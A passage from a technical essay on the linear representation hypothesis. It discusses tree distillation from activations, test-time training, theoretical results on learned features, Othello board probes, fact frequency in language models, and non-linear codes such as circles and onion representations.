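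| Depth | Network's accuracy | Distilled model, k = 10 | Distilled model, k = 200 | Share of clauses probed, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.652 | 0.679 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.791 | 0.667 | 0.675 | 5.5% |

At depth 2, the search with k = 200 probed all 1,734 candidates, so it can't have missed a true clause. The network made no errors, but the distilled model was wrong on 24% of inputs, so its errors must have come from the later steps. In those steps, the program ranked the clauses by probe error again, discarded 89 of the 289 for five of the vertices and 79 for the other, and built only two candidate trees per vertex from the rest. This ranking can easily discard a true clause if the probe errors are unreliable.

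Probing more clauses made little difference at any depth. In Boix-Adserà's experiments, by contrast, it raised the accuracy to 1.00 for nearly every tree.

Le and Weber don't report the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, which makes 0.757 hard to interpret. A single tree of depth 2 has four leaves, and if their outputs are random, there is a 50% chance that exactly three agree. In that case, always giving the more common answer is right on 75% of inputs. Six rounds of such trees may behave differently, but the distilled model could be little better than always giving the same answer.

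The counts of retained clauses are consistent with the problem of features that are always 0. With k = 10, the program kept 25 clauses for the last vertex listed, at every depth. These are the empty clause and its 24 one-literal extensions, so the program never extended a one-literal clause for that vertex. If the vertices are listed in order, this is vertex 6, the only one whose clauses can be nonzero. The other vertices' clauses are easier to predict, so they would fill the ten places.

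The task is also small enough to solve without these methods, by running the network on every input. Six vertices have 15 possible edges, which together with six starting bits make 21 input bits, or about 2.1 million inputs. The results would form a complete table of the network's answers. By comparison, 2^(nrl) is already 4.7 × 10²¹ at depth 2.

### Adapting a model to each input

Lee and colleagues list five works that use the linear representation hypothesis as a theoretical assumption. One is Boix-Adserà's, and the others concern test-time training, designing sparse autoencoders, adversarial attacks, and removing knowledge from language models. If the hypothesis is false for a particular model, feature or layer, a theorem that assumes it is still valid but does not apply there, so, as Lee and colleagues point out, the conclusions no longer hold.

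Work on test-time training uses a very different version of the hypothesis. Test-time training adjusts a model separately for each prediction, often by training it briefly on the examples most similar to the new input. This can improve accuracy even when the model has already been trained on those examples. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) propose in *Specialization after Generalization* that this happens because models have too few activations to handle all concepts at once.

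In this setting, each input x has a vector Φ(x) of d₁ concept values, at most s of which are non-zero. The correct output is a linear function of these values, w*·Φ(x), with unknown coefficients w*. The network has only a shorter vector Ψ(x) of d₂ activations, in which the concepts are in superposition.

This assumption concerns how the answer depends on the concepts, whereas the τ-LRH requires that a linear function of the activations recover each feature. Hübotter and colleagues do not need the concepts to be linearly accessible, and they estimate them using a sparse autoencoder with a non-linear step that keeps only the 16 largest values.

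To see why linearity matters, suppose Ψ(x) = AΦ(x) for a fixed matrix A with d₂ rows. A final layer with coefficients v then computes v·Ψ(x) = (Aᵀv)·Φ(x). The possible vectors Aᵀv form a space of at most d₂ dimensions, while w* can be any vector in d₁ dimensions. With d₁ = 4,096 concepts and d₂ = 512 activations, for most choices of w*, no final layer can match w*.

However, perhaps only 40 concepts matter for inputs similar to the current one. A final layer for these inputs only needs the right coefficients for those 40. Such a layer exists whenever the corresponding 40 columns of A are linearly independent, which is easily possible with 512 activations. A different set of inputs would need a different final layer, and test-time training finds one for each set.

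Under their assumptions, Hübotter and colleagues conclude that test-time training can generalise even when d₂ is only of order log d₁, while a single model cannot separate the meanings of all the concepts. This logarithmic dependence is plausible given Garg and colleagues' results, which also allow exponentially many features if few are active at once.

Sparsity and linearity alone would not be enough for this conclusion. If every input had its own concept, each Φ(x) would have a single non-zero entry and every function would be linear in Φ, as with the lookup table for the τ-LRH. Similar inputs would then share no concepts, so training on some would not help predict the answers for others. Hübotter and colleagues therefore also rely on the observations that inputs with similar activations have similar concepts, and that a few concepts are enough to predict the answers within a group of such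 inputs.

They checked these observations on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They took 512 activations per image from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and used a sparse autoencoder to estimate 4,096 concepts. For each test image, they trained a linear classifier on the 50 most similar training images.

About 180 concepts were active among those 50 images. A classifier that could choose which concepts to use needed only about 40 and reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for a single classifier used on all images. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Restricting the classifier to the concepts active in the test image removed nearly all of the gain. The restricted classifier often did better by ignoring some of those concepts, and on average it used only 11 of the 16.

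Training on the activations instead of the concepts gave almost the same accuracy, and the two methods chose the same category for about 89% of images. Hübotter and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary test-time training implicitly finds a solution that uses few concepts. But they replaced CLIP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, which are linear functions of the estimated concepts by construction. So the experiment shows how test-time training behaves when the activations are sums of concept vectors, but it doesn't test whether CLIP's own activations have that form. The replacement also lowered the single classifier's accuracy by about 6%, so the reconstructions leave out some information that matters for the task.

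If the benefit comes from a shortage of activations, it should shrink as models grow, a prediction that does not depend on the autoencoder. Hübotter and colleagues found this pattern in classifying handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs and in predicting text. The pattern supports their explanation, although larger models also make fewer errors, which leaves less room for any method to improve them.

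## Whether trained networks meet the assumption

Boix-Adserà's theorem on trees requires four things of a network. A linear function of the activations must give the value of each named feature, its coefficient vector must have a small norm, it must be correct on every input, and the named features must include the steps of the computation, which for a tree are the AND functions of its paths. A network can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

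The condition about steps can fail even in a network that computes a tree perfectly. The small tree worked out by hand earlier tests x₁, then outputs the opposite of x₂ if x₁ is true and x₃ if x₁ is false. Two ReLU neurons can compute it by adding max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₃ − x₁). Even with a third neuron that always outputs 1, no linear function of the activations equals x₁. On half of all inputs, the first two neurons both output 0, and x₁ is as likely to be true as false. The best linear prediction on those inputs is 1/2, so the average squared error over all inputs is 1/8. Probes for x₂ and x₃ have larger errors. Every one-literal clause therefore fails, the search stops, and the best tree it can build agrees with the network on only 75% of inputs.

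Adding the raw inputs to φ would let the search succeed on this tree, because it only has to read clauses with one literal. In deeper trees it also has to read clauses with two or more literals, which the raw inputs do not supply. So the theorem applies only if training produces networks with readable steps.

### What training on one junta makes readable

Boix-Adserà summarises proofs that, once gradient descent has trained a network on one junta of k variables, every junta on the same variables is a linear function of the activations. The length of the coefficient vector does not depend on d. Before training, some of these juntas needed a vector of length d^Ω(k), which grows at least as fast as a power of d whose exponent is proportional to k.

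The claim about untrained networks follows from the Fourier argument that limited the number of readable clauses. In any fixed representation, at most 4^k τ²B² sets of k variables can have a readable AND. There are about 166 million sets of three variables among 1,000, so τB must be at least 1,611 for every set to have a readable AND, and more than half of the sets require a τB over 1,100. For every set of five variables to have one, τB must be at least about 90,000. Random weights are no more likely to suit one set than another, so an untrained network can do better on the set that matters only by luck.

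The claim about trained networks rests on *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022), which studies very wide networks with one hidden layer and uniformly random inputs. Gradient descent first trains the hidden weights with the output weights fixed, then trains the output weights with the hidden weights fixed. After the first phase, in the limit of large d and many neurons, the activations depend only on the k relevant variables, which have 2^k possible settings. Dividing the activations by the square root of the number of neurons keeps B from growing with the width. The inner products between the scaled activation vectors for these settings form a 2^k × 2^k matrix.

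Abbe and colleagues prove that, for suitable juntas, the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is a positive number λ. Any function of the k variables with values between −1 and 1 then has a coefficient vector of length at most √(2^k/λ), which does not depend on d. The two-neuron network above has no such guarantee, because it produces only three different activation vectors for the eight settings of x₁, x₂ and x₃. In a wide network, the neurons start with different output weights, so the first phase gives them different hidden weights. If these hidden weights vary enough, the eight activation vectors are linearly independent.

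For a small junta, this result is relevant to all four conditions. If a tree tests only k variables, the AND function of each of its paths is a junta on those variables, so the steps are readable too. The reading is also nearly correct on every input. If the error depends only on the k variables and the average squared error is ε, the squared error at any one setting of those variables is at most 2^k ε. A network of finite width still depends slightly on the other variables, so the reading is approximate.

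But the result is weakest for the trees where Boix-Adserà's algorithm would help most. By the same Fourier argument, some function of k variables needs τB to be at least 2^(k/2), which is 1,024 for k = 20 and about 10¹⁵⁰ for k = 1,000. A tree's own clauses may be far easier to read from the activations than the hardest function of its variables, but the proof does not distinguish between them. If k is small, an algorithm can extract the junta with queries, without using the activations.

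### Which juntas qualify

A suitable junta must have the merged-staircase property. With inputs coded as +1 and −1, this means that its monomials can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new variable. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has the property, but x₁x₂x₃ alone does not.

The reason is that while the hidden weights are all close to zero, gradient descent changes a neuron's weight on a variable only if that variable appears as a monomial by itself. Once the neuron has some weight on x₁, its response depends on x₁, and the monomial x₁x₂ begins to change the neuron's weight on x₂. If the function is just x₁x₂x₃, no variable appears by itself, so the weights don't start growing. Abbe and colleagues prove that without the property, a number of examples proportional to d is not enough in their setting. A method that fits a linear function to fixed features needs on the order of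 d³ examples for either function.

Some functions with the property are still exceptions. Under the theorem, a function with the property is learnable with probability 1 if the coefficients of its monomials are drawn at random from a continuous range. The coefficients of a function whose values are 0 and 1 are not random in this way, because they are all multiples of 2^−k. There are finitely many such functions for a given k, so all of them could be exceptions without contradicting the theorem.

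The small tree is in fact an exception. In the ±1 coding it equals

(2 − x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃)/4,

which has the merged-staircase property, since x₂ and x₃ can come first and each product then adds only x₁. But the function does not change if we replace x₁ with −x₁, x₂ with −x₃ and x₃ with −x₂. In the idealised dynamics every neuron starts with zero weight on all three variables, so its weights must keep this symmetry throughout training. The weight on x₁ must then equal its own negative, so it stays at zero. The pushes from x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ cancel, and the network never picks up the variable at the root of the tree. Abbe and colleagues give a similar example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, whose symmetry also blocks learning.

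This means only that one hidden layer and a number of examples proportional to d are not enough to learn such trees. The ResNets in Boix-Adserà's experiments were deeper, and they learned trees of depth 2 over 100 variables from 100,000 examples, which is ten times d². The theorem he cites to explain these successes does not cover that setting. Its proof also uses an unusual activation function, a polynomial of degree 2^(8k), or about 17 million for three variables, although Abbe and colleagues describe how to extend it to most smooth functions.

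### Functions of a few directions

A junta depends on a few coordinates of the input, while a multi-index function depends on a few directions, which may mix all the coordinates. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) proves a parallel result for multi-index functions. The inputs are vectors of d independent normally distributed numbers, and the target is a polynomial of degree p in r directions.

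Training takes one large gradient step on the hidden weights and then fits only the output weights. The weight decay in that first step exactly cancels the initial hidden weights, so only the gradient remains. For each neuron, the gradient points approximately along Hw, where w is the neuron's initial weight vector and H is the target's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) averaged over inputs. Multiplying by H removes every direction on which the target does not depend, so after one step the initially random weight vectors lie close to the r relevant directions.

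This works only if H has rank r, so that no relevant direction disappears as well. The product x₁x₂ meets this condition, but x₁x₂x₃ does not, because each of its second derivatives is either 0 or a single variable, and both average to 0. Damian and colleagues show that the condition is necessary. Without it, any learner of a broad type that includes gradient descent needs about d^(p/2) examples to learn some polynomials in a single direction, although the step from their theorem to a number of examples is heuristic. For p = 6 and d = 1,000, that is a billion examples, compared with about a million when the condition holds, ignoring constants.

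They then keep the hidden layer and retrain the output weights on a different polynomial in the same directions. This requires on the order of r^p examples and neurons, however large d is. For three directions and degree 4, r^p is 81, while learning from scratch with fixed features would take about d⁴, or 10¹² for d = 1,000. Boix-Adserà restates the result as a bound on the coefficient vector that depends only on the number of directions. It holds for the average error over normally distributed inputs, so it supports the approximate form of the τ-LRH.

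### An argument from next-word prediction

Neither result covers language models, which have many layers and predict the next word. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) analyse a simplified version of this task, in which hidden binary concepts, such as royalty and gender, determine the next word. The preceding text fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.

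Their first theorem, like Park and colleagues' proofs, starts from the last-layer formula, in which the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are the inner product of the text's vector with the difference "queen" − "king". If the log-odds of the feminine word are the same in every text that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are, then "queen" − "king" and "woman" − "man" have the same inner product with the vector of every such text. They can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to all of those vectors, and are otherwise parallel.

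The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, which is unrealistic for language. For example, a feminine word is not equally likely in texts about nurses and texts about monarchs. Yet in simulations, Jiang and colleagues found linear representations even when they chose the dependencies between concepts at random. Their second theorem offers an explanation based on texts that determine the concept's value. The model should give "king" almost no probability after a text that implies a woman, and "queen" almost none after a text that implies a man. The difference between the two word vectors must therefore have a large positive inner product with one text vector and a large negative one with the other.

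This is a classification problem with two points. Gradient descent on an exponential loss is known to converge towards the direction that separates the points by the widest gap. That direction depends only on the two text vectors, so it is the same for every masculine–feminine pair. The proof assumes fixed text vectors, only two texts, a simplified loss and training that continues forever. It does not bound the length of any coefficient vector.

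Both theorems therefore apply only to the last layer. Lee and colleagues review studies in which probes and steering for sentiment and political perspective work best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, the fifteenth layer was best for a set of six properties, including truthfulness and sycophancy. Studies that found non-linear representations most often found them in the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. It is not a problem for Boix-Adserà's algorithm, which can include all layers in φ, but it means that the clearest linear features in language models have no theoretical explanation.

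### Reading an Othello board

Board games make better tests than language because a researcher knows exactly which features a player must track. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that learned to predict legal next moves from lists of moves alone. The paper reports that non-linear probes could recover the board from the transformer's activations, but that linear probes did poorly.

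In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reran the linear probes on the same network with different labels. Their probes classified each square as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move), "yours" or empty, instead of black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly at the first and fourth of eight layers, and at its best layer.

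| Probe | First layer | Fourth layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| Linear, on an untrained network | 37.0 | 35.5 | 37.0 |

The untrained network is a misleadingly weak baseline. Probes on it were less accurate than always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game, which is right 61.8% of the time. The linear probes for black and white were barely more accurate than this guess at the first layer.

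The black/white and mine/yours labels differ by an XOR with the player to move. If we code black as +1 and white as −1 for both the disc and the player to move, their product is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A network can represent both "mine" and the player to move linearly without representing their product, the disc's colour, linearly. So even if a linear probe reads two features almost perfectly, we can't infer that it will read their XOR, even when the XOR is as natural a feature as the colour of a disc.

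The finding about "mine" and "yours" holds in more than one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies between 90.8% and 99.5% across layers, and success even in a single-layer transformer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested several language models with a method that needs no labelled boards, and the method matched squares to board positions with up to 99% accuracy.

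An accuracy of 99.6% falls short of the exact τ-LRH. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe this accurate would get all 64 squares right on only about 77% of boards. The probe also needs only to give the correct label the highest score, whereas the τ-LRH requires the linear function to equal the feature's value.

### Common facts and rare ones

The facts a language model learns can appear anywhere from a few times to thousands of times in its training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether this frequency affects how linearly models represent facts in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied factual relations, such as that between a country and its largest city, in three models with publicly searchable training data.

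One study tested whether, for each relation, a matrix and a constant vector could turn the subject's activation vector in a middle layer into the vector from which the model predicts the object. For example, the subject might be "France" and the object "Paris". The study computed the matrix and constant vector from the model's derivatives, averaged over eight examples. It then used them to edit the subject's vector and scored them by how often the model gave the answer that belonged to another subject.

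This score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and object occurred together in the training data. The average score exceeded 0.9 once pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. The stage of training hardly mattered, and a relation that passed the threshold early was already linear by then.

The relation between a star and its constellation is one example below the threshold, with pairs occurring together about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits with the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. The model has therefore learned most of these facts, but one linear map does not capture how it retrieves them. Requiring one map to work for all constellations is a stricter test than probing for a single feature, because a probe for "this star is in Orion"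 might succeed even when no such map exists.

Merullo and colleagues present a correlation, and nobody has yet trained the same model with the frequencies changed. Frequent relations may also be simpler. But frequency is a plausible cause, and Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose a mechanism in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They model an activation vector as a sum of a few feature vectors plus noise from having seen too few examples. When they compared pairs of models, the similarities between words matched more closely across models for common words. The trend was consistent with noise that shrinks as one over the square root of a word's frequency, in which case a word 100 times rarer would have ten times as much noise.

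If this is right, the effect of the noise depends on the length of the coefficient vector, since noise of length η can shift the reading w·φ(x) by as much as ‖w‖η. Suppose activation vectors have length 1 and the noise has length 0.05. A readout with ‖w‖ = 1 is then off by at most 0.05, while one with ‖w‖ = 10 can be off by 0.5, enough to confuse a 0 with a 1. Features with long coefficient vectors would be the first to fail on rare inputs. Deep trees may have a similar problem, since only one random input in 1,024 follows a given path of ten tests. However, the thresholds for facts in language models may not apply to clauses.

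### Circles, spirals and onions

The counterexamples that Lee and colleagues collect against the strong version of the hypothesis differ in what they imply for a linear readout.

Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction puts the days in order, because Sunday is next to Monday. But each point's two coordinates are linear functions of the activations, so the projection onto any day's direction is also linear. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the projection onto Thursday's direction is 1 for Thursday, 0.62 for Wednesday and Friday, and lower for the other days, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates Thursday from the rest.

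The τ-LRH requires more, because a linear function would have to equal 1 on Thursday and 0 on every other day. Seven such functions, one for each day, need seven dimensions, but the circle provides only two coordinates and a constant. If all days are equally common, the best linear readout from the circle explains one third of the variance of "it is Thursday". The circle therefore rules out the one-direction picture and the exact readout of single days, but not a readout with a threshold. The circle is only a two-dimensional part of the activation vector, and the rest may contain the missing information.

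Numbers in addition problems lie on a spiral in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, according to work by Kantamneni and Tegmark that Lee and colleagues cite. Whether a linear probe can recover a number's size depends on the kind of spiral. On a helix, which is shaped like a coiled spring, size can correspond to position along the axis, which is a linear function of the activations. The angle gives the number's position in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit, as it does for the days of the week. On a flat spiral, size would correspond to distance from the centre, which is not a linear function of the activations.

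The onion-like codes that Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 are a more serious problem. They studied GRUs, a type of recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. These networks use magnitude to mark an item's position in the sequence, so that the representations form concentric layers. A single neuron can illustrate the difficulty. Let s₁ and s₂ be two symbols, each +1 or −1, and store them as

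φ = s₁ + s₂/2.

The four combinations give the values −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so no information is lost. The sign of φ gives s₁, but s₂ alternates between −1 and +1 as φ increases, so no cut-off can separate its two values. The best linear readout explains only 20% of the variance in s₂. To find s₂, a decoder must first compute s₁ and subtract it.

The onion code matters most of these examples for Boix-Adserà's theorem, because it shows that gradient descent can produce a network that stores and uses a feature no linear probe could find.

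### How long the coefficient vectors are

Probing studies usually report accuracy, which does not determine τ, because doubling all the coefficients of a linear classifier without a constant term leaves every classification unchanged. The distillation experiments described earlier do not establish a value of τ either. Checkervarty found that a few hundred examples are enough to train some probes on a language model. This is indirect evidence that those features do not need very long coefficient vectors, which would probably take more examples to learn.

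A lower bound on the readout vector's length would be easy to measure. Let μ₁ be the average activation vector over inputs where a feature equals 1, and μ₀ the average where it equals 0. An exact readout w satisfies w·(μ₁ − μ₀) = 1, so ‖w‖ is at least 1/‖μ₁ − μ₀‖. In the two-neuron XOR network from the beginning, with all four inputs equally likely, the averages are (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). They are 0.5 apart, so the bound is 2, close to the true length of 2.24. If a fitted vector's error on new inputs is within the tolerance, its length is an upper bound on the τ that the approximate assumption needs.

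These measurements could also test the theory of juntas. With three relevant variables and B fixed, the length that an untrained network needs should grow at least as fast as d^1.5 for a typical set of variables. After training, the length should no longer grow with d.

### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

Nanda and colleagues found that the Othello network uses the directions that the probes read. They added the probe's vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at every layer, to change the owner of one disc, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board in 1,000 test positions. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the vector for "empty", to erase a disc, reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

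Nanda and colleagues also found that linear probes could detect an intermediate step, which discs the current move was flipping, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of up to 97 out of 100. Subtracting the corresponding vector for one flipped disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. They had not expected this step, although flips are a natural part of working out a board, because a transformer with eight layers cannot update the board move by move through a game of up to 60 moves. A researcher who had listed the steps of the computation in advance might well have left flips out, or assumed that the network used them for move-by-move updates.

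From about the middle of the game, the network also began to represent the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Yet changing the network's representation of the board in late positions still changed its predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors on average. The network thus seems to have more than one way to find the legal moves, and a probe that recovers the board would not reveal the others.

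The constellations show the opposite gap, since the model recalls the fact in a way that the linear map does not capture. In other cases, the linear structure comes first. At one point in training, edits for the food-country relation succeeded 65% of the time, although the model answered only 42% of such questions correctly. By the end of training, the two scores were within 11 percentage points of each other on average.

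### Inputs unlike the training data

A probe can fail on inputs unlike its training examples. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect black discs in Othello, using only positions where Black is about to move. In those positions "black" and "mine" are the same feature, so the probe could be about 99% accurate. When White is about to move, "mine" means white, so the probe would label most white discs as black and most black discs as white. The original test results would not reveal this problem.

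Random bit strings can cause a similar failure in tree extraction, as in the medical records example. An average squared error of ε on the original distribution becomes at most Cε on a new one if the new distribution makes no input more than C times as likely. But a random string that could never occur in real data has probability zero under the original distribution, so no finite C exists and the error can be arbitrarily large.

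Some evidence suggests that linear structure can survive outside normal conditions. As Nanda and colleagues recount, researchers in the original Othello study edited the network's activations to correspond to boards that no legal game can reach, and the network still predicted moves that would be legal on those boards. Because the researchers edited the activations directly, the test shows that later layers respond sensibly to unusual boards, but not whether earlier layers would encode an unusual input correctly.

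A short coefficient vector limits how much a probe's reading can change between inputs with similar activations. If the vector's length is at most τ and the activations for two inputs are within a distance r of each other, the readings differ by at most τr. With τ = 10 and r = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1, so if the probe reads one input correctly and the other has the same value of the feature, the second reading is also close to correct. Applying this guarantee requires knowing that the feature's value is the same and how far apart the activations are. That distance is easy to measure on a trained network, even for unlabelled inputs.
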